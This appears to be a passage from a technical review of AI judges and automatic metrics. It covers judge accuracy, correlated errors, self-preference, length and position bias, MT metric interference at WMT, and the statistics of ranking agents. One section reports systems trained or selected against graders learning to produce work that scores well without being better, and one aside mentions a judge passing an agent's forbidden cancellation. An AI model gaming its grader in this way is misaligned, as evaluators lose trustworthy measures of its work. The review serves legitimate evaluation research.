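Zhao and colleagues made grading easier with more detailed rubrics, in which each item names one expected outcome and the evidence needed to check it. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has tools and can see reference materials. It agreed with settled human labels on 96.9 percent of 732 items, and on a separate set of 556 items it gave the same verdict in all three sessions for 553. Without tools, the same model had a balanced accuracy of 90.2 percent on RuVerBench's reports and 81.3 percent on its coding trajectories. Plain agreement and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that tools and well-specified items can make a cheap model a good grader.

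A judge can apply an overly rigid item with almost no mistakes, so high item agreement does not show that the items are fair.

### RAND's five ways to prompt a judge

Many benchmark builders try to improve a judge with more elaborate prompts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested whether this works. The study used 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 transcripts of agents trying to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert scores as a percentage of the scale. Dev and colleagues did not try every method on every set.

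| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| One listed item per call | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Prompt tuned on artificial examples | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The plain rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. Automatic tuning probably failed because the artificial examples did not resemble the real ones closely enough.

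The result for one item per call seems to contradict RuVerBench, where judging items together made verdicts much less accurate. But Dev and colleagues measured errors in total scores, in which a point wrongly given can cancel a point wrongly withheld, while Peng and colleagues counted every wrong verdict. The models RAND tested were also older and did not reason at length before answering. Judging one item per call did help some of the weaker models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology from 26.3 to 15.5 percent. The RAND study gives a reason to start with a plain prompt, but it covered only 70 agent transcripts, each graded by one expert, so it doesn't show that a plain prompt is best for long work.

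### What item errors do to scores

The earlier formula for a reported pass rate, which used the rates of false fails and false passes, can also be written with sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). If p is the share of work that is really good, the reported rate is, on average,

(Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp).

The factor in front of p determines how much of a real difference between two systems appears in their scores. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, the factor is 0.8. Two systems that really meet 60 and 50 percent of the items will then score 58 and 50, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 8. For Im's main judge, the factor is about 0.04, so a 10-point gap would shrink to less than half a point. Anyone who has measured the two error rates can also use the formula to estimate p from an observed score.

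Error rates at that level are realistic. In *ShellBench*, human annotators checked 278 of the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed 186 of the 202 items that the annotators considered met (a sensitivity of 92 percent) and failed 64 of the 76 that they considered unmet (a specificity of 84 percent). *ShellBench* stratified the sample by item type and by the judge's verdict, so the rates over the whole benchmark may differ.

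Judge errors do more damage when a deliverable must meet every item. With ten items, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and independent errors passes only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of fully correct work. It passes about 4 percent of work that misses exactly one item, because it must pass the nine met items and also wrongly pass the missed one. If all the imperfect work misses just one item, a 10-point gap in the share of fully correct work appears as a gap of about 3 points in the pass rate.

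*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of open research problems that uses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. A changed verdict on a single item can reverse the result for a whole submission, so the benchmark tests the judges by having each grade 52 submissions four times. It compares the overall decisions as well as the verdicts on single items.

The *Continual Learning Exam* has 27 items per assignment on average, and an agent must meet all of them. If its judge had a 3.1 percent chance of wrongly failing each met item, independently of the others, only about 42 percent of flawless submissions would pass. Each task consists of five assignments in a row, and one failure ends the task, so an agent wrongly failed on the first assignment can lose all five.

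The results rule out this worst case. First assignments average 19 items, so in the worst case about 55 percent of flawless submissions would pass. Claude Opus 5 passed 79 percent of first assignments with a single attempt. Some of the judge's 23 disagreements with the human labels must be false passes or labeling mistakes, or the errors must cluster in a few submissions.

### When errors are correlated

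A judge's errors within one submission are rarely independent. If the judge opens the wrong version of a spreadsheet, it may mark every item as failed. Suppose a judge grades 90 percent of items correctly and a submission must pass all ten items. Then 35 percent of fully correct submissions pass if the judge's errors are independent, and 90 percent pass if it always gets either all ten items right or all ten wrong. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between, so a benchmark that requires every item to pass should measure how often whole submissions get the right result, because this can't be calculated from item accuracy alone.

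Combining votes does not correct a mistake that appears in every vote. Using different models as judges partly solves this problem. In RuVerBench, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on reports and 21 percent on coding.

Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that such a panel might do little or no better than its best judge. They had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 732 items as their own judge. Their judge differed from the human labels on 23 items, Opus on 20 and Sol on 33. Each item has only two possible labels, so when two judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' judge and Opus disagreed on 25 items, so they shared (23 + 20 − 25) / 2 = 9 errors. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share fewer than one. Opus and Sol also shared 9 errors, and Sol and Zhao and colleagues' judge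 shared 2. A majority vote of all three would therefore be wrong on between 16 and 20 items, compared with 20 for Opus alone. Some of the shared errors may really be mistakes in the human labels.

Judges can also share an error when they rely on the same source. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) had a second judge regrade 207 of 1,850 runs. The second judge was 0.16 points more lenient on a scale that goes up to 4. The same two agents stayed on top, though the order in the middle was uncertain. But both judges relied on the same model-written analysis of each agent's code, so comparing their scores cannot reveal a mistake in that analysis.

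### Judges match people, so are they good enough?

The argument for relying on judges is that benchmarks have long accepted human grades, so grades from a judge as accurate as a person should be just as acceptable, at a fraction of the cost. The results on RuVerBench's reports support this, as do those of *WorldBench* (2026), where three judges ranked the agents exactly as human annotators did, though the judges were slightly more lenient. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, judges that weren't given the right answers scored a correct run above an incorrect one 93 to 98 percent of the time.

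Whether a judge can replace human graders depends largely on how skilled those graders are. RAND's judge came closer to the expert scores on essays than three administrative assistants did, and on biology it was about level with three research assistants who had little training in the subject. It also cost less than a thousandth as much. These results are a good reason to replace non-expert graders, but they aren't evidence that a judge could replace an accountant or an engineer. On coding trajectories, where RuVerBench's annotators had relevant skills, the best judge made about twice as many errors as they did.

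The argument also assumes that equally accurate graders do equal harm when they are wrong. If a benchmark divides its grading evenly among twenty people, one person's odd reading of an item affects a twentieth of the grades, while a single judge applies its odd reading to every submission. If that reading hurts some agents more than others, it can change the ranking, as can a judge's preference for work by its own model family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that misjudging even 10 to 15 percent of trajectories can substantially change the ranking of agents.

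Judges can therefore check specific items when they have the relevant evidence, and they can tell apart agents whose performance differs widely. There is much weaker support for trusting a judge's unaided verdict on a whole task, or pass rates that require every item to be correct.

Before relying on a judge, a team can have experts grade a few hundred of the same items without seeing the judge's verdicts, as *ShellBench* did. The sample needs plenty of both passes and fails, because high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on one of them. On *ShellBench*'s safety items, the annotators confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, even though overall agreement was 89.9 percent.

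## Graders that favour some systems, and systems trained to please graders

More tasks can make up for a grader's errors only if the errors affect all systems equally. In the earlier example, two systems that do 60 and 50 percent of their tasks well had average scores of 52 and 45 percent when the errors affected both equally. When the grader rejected 40 percent of the better system's good work because of its bullet points, that system's average fell to 40 percent, below the other system's 45. The table shows how often a benchmark would rank the better system first, assuming independent scores.

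| Number of tasks | Errors fall evenly | Grader dislikes bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 24% |
| 400 | 98% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% |

A larger benchmark is more likely to rank the systems correctly when the grader's errors fall evenly on both, but more likely to rank them incorrectly when the grader is biased as in this example. The bias doesn't have to be this large, because the better system's average score falls below the other's once the grader rejects about 32 percent of the better system's good work.

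### BLEU and a rule-based system

Translation researchers had met this problem by 2006, when Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their counterexamples was a rule-based system, which translates with handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. Compared with statistical systems, which learn from existing human translations, its BLEU score was much lower than its human ratings would suggest.

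A likely reason is that a statistical system picks up common phrases from its training translations, and the reference often contains the same phrases. A rule-based system can express the meaning equally well and match fewer of them. This bias is separate from the one caused by a reference's own style, and the two add up. Besides the wrong rankings, Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that researchers had dismissed some lines of work as unpromising because they did not raise BLEU.

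### Choosing outputs with the metric that scores them

Nobody had designed the statistical systems' phrases to please BLEU in particular. Later developers began to use metrics inside their systems. A system can generate many candidate translations and submit the one that a metric likes best. In reranking, a metric that needs no reference scores each candidate. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric M that needs references, and lets the candidates serve as references for one another. From candidates h₁ to h_n, it picks the h with the highest value of

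(M(h, h₁) + … + M(h, h_n)) / n.

A system can choose among candidate outputs by picking the one that a metric rates as most similar to the others. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for what happens when the same metric, or a related one, is also used to evaluate the system.

Selection inflates scores even when the metric's errors are random. Suppose the candidates' quality and the metric's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will score about 26 points above the average candidate, but only about 13 of those points reflect quality. The other 13 are error, because the winner is usually a candidate that the metric overrates. On a second metric with independent errors, the same candidate would score about 13 points above average. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of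 0.5, it would score about 20 points above average.

Researchers had often assumed that a different metric was a safe check. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, using Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 candidates for each text. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. Ordinary decoding here takes the most likely next word at each step and uses no metric.

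| Translation chosen with | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |

When MetricX or any of the COMET metrics is used to choose translations, scores rise on all of these metrics. Scores fall only on chrF, a simple character-based metric. A developer who chose translations with MetricX and checked them with XCOMET would conclude that the improvement was real.

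Kovacs and colleagues then had human raters use MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric generally did not improve on ordinary decoding, and in four combinations of metric and language pair it made the translations significantly worse. Each translation had only one rater, but the same rater graded all versions of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters can't explain the result.

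In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has been shipped, and the seller answers "not yet". Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It reads smoothly, and MetricX scored it 0.26 and the ordinary translation 0.66, where lower is better. The human rater gave it 11 penalty points and the ordinary translation 1. MBR decoding with MetricX doesn't use the source text, so if many candidates contain the same invented detail, they raise one another's scores.

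Earlier studies had found that people did prefer translations chosen with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that current models write fluently without help. Their explanation is plausible, because when candidates differ little in quality, most of the difference between their scores is error in the metric, and choosing the highest score mostly selects for that error.

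Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with a different translation model. For English to Chinese, using COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain that large normally means people prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time. But BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2, and BLEURT, a trained metric that correlates strongly with COMET, also fell slightly. The distortion came from a minority of sentences. COMET and chrF still agreed on the direction of change for about 63 percent of all sentences, so a spot check of a few translations could easily miss the problem.

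### The gap between automatic and human rankings

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking. In the human evaluation, it won in 8 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9, counting ties. The organisers think the mismatch likely arose because Unbabel's system used COMET for MBR decoding and the automatic ranking relied partly on a COMET metric.

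For 2025, the organisers used a broader panel of graders: MetricX, two COMET metrics and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which scored translations using a published prompt called GEMBA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters graded systems for 16 pairs, and it was statistically level with first place in only two of them. For English to Japanese, they ranked it between 8th and 12th.

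Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with two graders as the reward: a larger version of one of the panel's COMET metrics, and the GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek V3. The organisers think this may explain the gap. They had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their outputs, but the prompt was public and some participants trained on it. The system still beat every other entry in the conference's restricted category for 10 language pairs, so the training may have improved it, though by less than the automatic scores suggest.

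Other systems that used metrics in training or selection also dropped when people graded them. For Command A, a higher automatic score did not always mean a higher human score. The version entered for WMT got a better panel score than the ordinary version in all seven language pairs where the panel and human raters graded both versions. The raters scored it higher in five of these pairs and lower in two. Its human score was 85.6 against the ordinary version's 86.8 from Czech to German, and 34.6 against 74.0 from English to Egyptian Arabic.

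### Preferences of language models as judges

Much of the research on judges' preferences began with short chat answers, such as replies to the two-turn questions in MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark. Those results show what to look for in longer work, but not how large the effects are in that work.

Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which judges favoured outputs from their own model family, and a third that found the same in translation. These studies used short texts.

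WMT25 offers a rough test, on paragraphs, of whether a model favours its own work, because GPT-4.1 was both a competitor and one of the five graders. The panel scored Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-4.1 in 13 of the 14 language pairs where it graded both, and human raters did so in 12 of the 14. GPT-4.1 therefore gained no visible advantage over Gemini, though any preference for its own work would have counted for only a fifth of the panel's score.

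The best-known case on long professional tasks is GDPval's automated grader, a version of GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with experts less on capable OpenAI models. A preference for its own family would produce this pattern, but experts also agree less with one another about strong models' work, so lower agreement alone doesn't prove self-preference. The direction of the disagreements is a better test. The grader favours its own family if it prefers GPT-5's deliverable much more often than experts do and does not do the same for equally good work by Claude.

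A judge model can rank another company's model first, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Claude Opus 4.6 in GDPval-AA. This shows only that any preference for Google's models was too small to put one of them first.

**Length.** The evidence that judges prefer longer answers also comes mainly from short chat replies. For long work, the legal study by Yang and colleagues measured people's preferences and found that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length. A judge that imitates human preferences may also favour longer work.

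Length does not always help, however. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate with GDPval's experts by 5 points using instructions that included a request to avoid excess verbosity. The instructions also asked for checks of layout and correctness, so it is unclear how much the shorter text contributed. A benchmark team can test whether its own judge rewards length by padding some deliverables with repetition and grading them again.

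How a judge rates presentation depends on the form in which it receives the work. In GDPval, GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude lost most often because it didn't follow the instructions. A judge that receives only the text extracted from a slide deck would miss many of GPT-5's faults and much of Claude's advantage. A judge that receives images of the slides but doesn't check the figures would be biased towards Claude. The two judges could therefore rank the models differently, even if each scored consistently.

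A confident or polite tone can have a similar effect. Politeness may explain why Im's judge passed the forbidden cancellation, but one example doesn't show how often tone changes a verdict. To measure that, someone could write cautious and confident versions of the same deliverable, changing only the tone, and compare their grades.

Norman and colleagues found that some judges prefer whichever deliverable they read first. Suppose a judge picks the first deliverable regardless of quality in 30 percent of comparisons, and correctly prefers an agent's work in 70 percent of the rest. The agent's win rate will be 79 percent if its work always comes first and 49 percent if it always comes second. With a random order, the expected win rate is 64 percent.

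Randomizing the order turns position bias into noise. The agent's lead looks smaller than it is, but no system gains an unfair advantage from its position. Judging every pair in both orders has the same effect on the average and also shows how often the verdict changes. Neither method corrects length or style bias, because changing the order doesn't change how long or polished a deliverable is.

### When the score becomes the training reward

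In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics. Chen and colleagues argue that a list of separate criteria gives a model more detailed feedback than one overall score, and they cite evidence that checklists make better rewards.

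The model also learns from the same detail how to earn points. Training repeats the selection described above over many rounds, and what the model learns carries over to new tasks. A model trained on the sales memo's rubric would learn to include a revenue figure and a recommendation in every memo. Its score could reach 100 percent without its recommendations becoming more useful to the manager.

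Translation researchers have measured weaker and stronger forms of this. In a mild form, a metric only selects the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. The table gives the results for English to Chinese.

| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
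| Random selection | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Training on any of the selections beats training on random data on all three metrics, so the improvement is probably real. But each metric gives the best score to the model trained on data selected using that metric, so the table doesn't show which selection is best.

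Using the metric as the reward can do more damage. Pombal and colleagues cite work in which models optimised for BLEURT produced absurd translations that BLEURT scored highly. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a less extreme case, a competent system whose automatic rank is well above its human rank. These cases compare finished systems, so they don't show when in training the automatic and human scores began to diverge.

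Training an agent against a judge can also invalidate earlier tests of that judge. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good work and 10 percent of bad work, and the agent does half its tasks well. The agent's score is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 percent. If the agent learns during training to produce bad work that the judge passes 40 percent of the time, its score rises to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 percent, even though it still does only half its tasks well. The judge hasn't changed and may still pass only 10 percent of other agents' bad work, so evaluators have to measure its error rates again on the trained agent's work.

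Developers can watch for this during training by having experts grade samples from several stages without knowing which stage each came from. They can also keep some rubric items out of training. If the training score keeps rising while the experts' grades and the scores on the unused items stay flat, the agent is learning the grader's habits. The unused items are the weaker check because the same expert usually writes them and the same judge applies them, so they can share the faults of the items used in training.

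Using a grader to select outputs can cause the same problem without any training. To improve GPT-5's results on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had it make four attempts at each task and let a GPT-5 judge pick one. They measured the improvement with human experts, which avoids most of the circularity. OpenAI's public grader would probably have overstated the improvement, because it is also based on GPT-5.

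### Which checks are independent enough

**A judge from another model family** removes the most obvious reason for self-preference, but it may still share other preferences, as an experiment by Pombal and colleagues suggests. They used one of two language models built for grading, Prometheus 2 or InstructScore, to choose Chinese-English translations, then scored the chosen translations with both.

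| Translation chosen with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.8 | 47.0 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.0 | 47.2 |

Higher is better in every column. Each judge scores the translations it chose much higher than ordinary ones, and those the other judge chose slightly higher. COMET and chrF scores fall in both cases. No people graded these translations, so it is unclear which graders were right. A developer who checked one judge against the other would have missed the disagreement with COMET and chrF.

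**A held-out grader** is one that played no part in building the system or choosing its outputs. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one COMET metric and evaluates them with five other metrics, plus human raters for English to Japanese. One of the five, xCOMET, is closely related to the selection metric, so a high xCOMET score adds little evidence. BLEU and chrF++ are more independent, and the human ratings are the best evidence, though they cover only one language pair.

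A grader that works very differently from a compromised one is more independent, but it may also be less accurate. Pombal and colleagues tested how well metrics compared Unbabel's WMT24 system with other strong systems, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human raters. COMET, the metric used to choose the system's translations, scored 0.68. Three possible replacements scored lower, with xCOMET and MetricX at 0.65 and chrF at 0.46.

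Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET. They trained a program to predict COMET's scores from those of other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. They then replaced the suspect scores with the program's predictions. This raised the result from 0.678 to 0.685, too small a gain for the method to replace human grading.

Averaging the scores from a panel of graders reduces only the errors that the graders don't share. If all of them overrate a system by 6 points, their average score will also be 6 points too high.

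In a study by Popov and colleagues, a panel of judges built on three different models found 82 percent of the serious errors that experts had marked in English-Russian translations, while a single call to GPT-5.4 found 75 percent. Combining different models also worked better than calling one model repeatedly. But the texts were short, and the study did not test whether a system trained to please the panel could get higher scores than its work deserved.

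A panel can also be used to choose outputs. Kovacs and colleagues ranked candidate translations with several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. Human raters found the results significantly better than ordinary translations. Different metrics overrate different bad translations, so few bad translations rank well on all of them. However, any metric used to choose a translation is then a less reliable check on its quality.

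All the graders on a panel can fail together. This happened with WMT25's translations into Egyptian Arabic, many of which were in Modern Standard Arabic. On the panel's scale, 1 is best.

| System | Panel | Human raters, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

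The raters judged the panel's four top-ranked systems nearly worthless. The prompt for the two language models named the target language, but the panel as a whole still gave high scores to fluent text in the wrong variety of the language. Although the five graders came from several developers, their judgements on this point were not independent.

**Expert checks of the top systems** would have exposed the four favourites at once but missed the best systems. The seven systems that raters scored highest all ranked below the panel's top six, so experts who graded only the top six would have seen none of them. To catch underrating as well as overrating, experts also have to see work from further down the ranking.

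At WMT25, the automatic ranking largely determined which systems people graded. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad outliers, and to adjust the sampling as results came in to keep the work affordable.

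## From single grades to rankings when tasks are few and long

An average can be right even when many of the grades behind it are wrong, and translation researchers rely on this. Suppose one system's translation of every sentence is 2 points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and a metric's error on each translation has a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the metric scores the better translation higher only 53 percent of the time. Its average over 1,000 sentences puts the better system first 99 percent of the time, because most of the errors cancel. Over 50 sentences, it does so 69 percent of the time.

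Averaging becomes unreliable when the systems are close. If the gap is half a point instead of 2 points, averaging over even 1,000 sentences gives the right order only 71 percent of the time. Averaging also doesn't remove grader bias.

### How weak systems flatter a metric

For years, WMT tested metrics by correlating systems' average metric scores with their average human scores. These correlations were often above 0.9. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outliers, systems far better or worse than the rest, could produce such a figure almost on their own. Nearly any metric will give a terrible system a low score, and one distant point is enough to make the scores appear to lie along a line.

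To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median score. They multiplied the median of these distances by 1.483 and removed any system more than 2.5 times that amount away from the median score. They avoided the mean and standard deviation because outliers distort both. The table shows some of the results for WMT 2019. The metric YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference.

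| Language pair | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English-German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English-German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English-Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati-English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English-German, two of the 22 systems were outliers. Among the other 20, YiSi-2's scores had no relation to the human scores. For Gujarati-English, most metrics overrated a poor system, so leaving that system out hides their mistake. Reporting the correlations both with and without outliers is safer.

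A correlation among only the best few systems is hardly more informative, because four systems are too few to show whether a metric fails on strong ones. In German-English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human scores for the top four systems but a perfect correlation for those ranked second to fifth.

Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of cases. Even for differences of 3 to 5 points, they found none in about a quarter. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points. A BLEU score alone could not establish that such gains were real, though some may have been real but too small for the human evaluation to detect.

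### Counting correct decisions

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore proposed pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs that the metric and the human raters order the same way) / (all pairs).

Their data came from Microsoft, where paid bilingual raters had scored about 500 sentences from each system. In the table, a clear difference is one that was significant in the human scores. The last column is calculated from the other two.

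| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a clear difference | Remaining 1,627 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 70% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 61% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 60% |

COMET rarely misranks clearly different systems but often misranks close ones. Part of this drop in accuracy does not come from COMET, since the human ranking of two close systems may itself be due to chance.

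Kocmi and colleagues then ignored every pair for which the difference in the metric's scores was not significant. COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4 to 95.1 percent and BLEU's from 74.6 to 83.4 percent. But this excluded about a third of the pairs for COMET, and human raters had seen a clear difference in 17 percent of those.

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for a lucky guess about two equal systems. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, also takes into account how certain each verdict is:

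SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_h − p_m|).

Here p_h is a p-value calculated from the human scores, and p_m is one calculated from the metric's scores. Values near 0 are strong evidence that system A is better than system B, values near 1 are strong evidence for B, and 0.5 favours neither. To calculate a p-value, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual sentences and records the new difference between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the fraction of repeats in which the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

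Suppose p_h is 0.45 and p_m is 0.55, so neither the raters nor the metric can separate the systems. The metric scores 0.90 on this pair under SPA but 0 under pairwise accuracy. If p_h is 0.01 and p_m is 0.45, the metric ranks the pair correctly but with almost no evidence, and it scores 0.56 under SPA and 1 under pairwise accuracy.

SPA also separates metrics better. On WMT 2022's English-German data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while SPA gave each metric a different score. WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level measure in 2024 and, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used it again in 2025. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) still uses it as the main measure.

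The same caution applies to agent leaderboards, whether they list pass rates or Elo ratings. A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores across agents that range from very weak to excellent, even if the judge is little better than chance at ordering the top three. Benchmark teams should therefore test a judge on several agents of similar strength and report separately how accurately it ranks pairs of them. When the judge and the available tasks can't separate two agents, the leaderboard should show a tie.

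### Four sources of error in an average score

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks r times each, and each attempt gets k independent grades. The expected squared error of its average score is

σ_T²/n + σ_R²/(nr) + σ_G²/(nrk) + b².

The task spread, σ_T, is the standard deviation of the agent's true average result across tasks. It matters because the benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks someone might give the agent. The run spread, σ_R, describes how much repeated attempts at the same task differ, and σ_G is the random error in a single grade. The last term, b, is the bias common to all tasks, such as a judge's general leniency. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the first three terms.

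In this example, scores range from 0 to 1, the task spread is 0.4, grader noise is 0.2, and each task gets one attempt and one grade. Without run variation, the standard error with 50 tasks is √((0.16 + 0.04)/50), or about 0.063. The last column of the table adds a common bias of 0.05.

| Tasks | Standard error | Typical error including bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
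| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

Adding tasks lowers the standard error more than adding grades or runs. Three independent grades for each of the 50 deliverables would lower it only from 0.063 to 0.059, while 150 tasks with one grade each would lower it to 0.037. If scores also vary between runs, with a spread of 0.3, 50 tasks with one run each give a standard error of 0.076. Running each task five times would lower it to 0.061, while using those 250 runs on 250 different tasks would lower it to 0.034.

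Only some of a judge's errors belong in σ_G. If the judge misreads one task the same way every time, extra votes don't reduce the error, but adding tasks reduces its effect, so it behaves like part of the task spread. If the judge is too lenient on every task, the error belongs in b.

Measurements of these terms differ between benchmarks. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, used an AI agent to build coding benchmarks from merged code changes at Meta. In two of the benchmarks, with 105 and 150 tasks, the task accounted for 65 to 73 percent of the variation in scores and the grader for 11 to 24 percent. Repetition accounted for almost none, although up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. Replacing a GPT-5.5 judge with Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the agents in the same order. At least one of the two judges therefore has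 a large bias that is common to all the agents and would not affect a ranking.

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) found a very different split when the judges were agents playing different personas. Differences between tasks accounted for 24 to 29 percent of the variation in scores, and 71 to 75 percent came from judges reacting differently to the same task. A single judge's scores were almost impossible to reproduce, but the average of 32 judges barely changed when the panel graded again. Collecting more grades is therefore worthwhile on such a benchmark. Because the split differs between benchmarks, a team should measure these sources of variation on its own benchmark before deciding what to add.

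For repeated runs, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single run has reliability ρ, the average of r runs has reliability

rρ / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0.5, four runs raise the reliability to 0.8. This reliability measures how well the scores separate agents on the tasks they attempted, but not whether other tasks would give the same result.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

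If two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference between them. Let ρ now be the correlation between the two agents' true results across tasks. With the same assumptions as in the 50-task example, the standard error of the difference is

√((2σ_T²(1 − ρ) + 2σ_G²)/n).

If the two agents are graded on separate sets of 50 tasks, ρ is zero and the standard error of the difference between them is 0.089. If they are graded on the same 50 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.069 when ρ is 0.5 and to 0.047 when ρ is 0.9. A bias common to both agents also cancels in the difference.

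Testing models on the same tasks can make a comparison much more precise. Shahidi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on the same 552 tasks, and the models passed 65.8 and 60.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 1.6 to 8.9 points. If each model had attempted a separate set of 552 tasks, the interval would have been about −0.4 to 11 points, too wide to rule out that the models were equal. They would have needed about 2.4 times as many tasks to get the same precision.

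Even with pairing, a very small benchmark cannot reliably rank models. When Shahidi and colleagues compared four Claude models on 52 tasks, one pair of models had different results on only three tasks and another pair on seven. Two equally good models that differ on three tasks would split them 3–0, in either direction, a quarter of the time, so even winning all three is weak evidence that a model is better.

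### What longer tasks do to the error

Long tasks cost more to write, run and grade, so a fixed budget pays for fewer of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which range from 33 web-assistance tasks in AssistantBench to 307 programming problems in USACO. For some test sets, the table compares the standard error of a 50 percent pass rate with one attempt per item, which is the largest the error can be at any pass rate.

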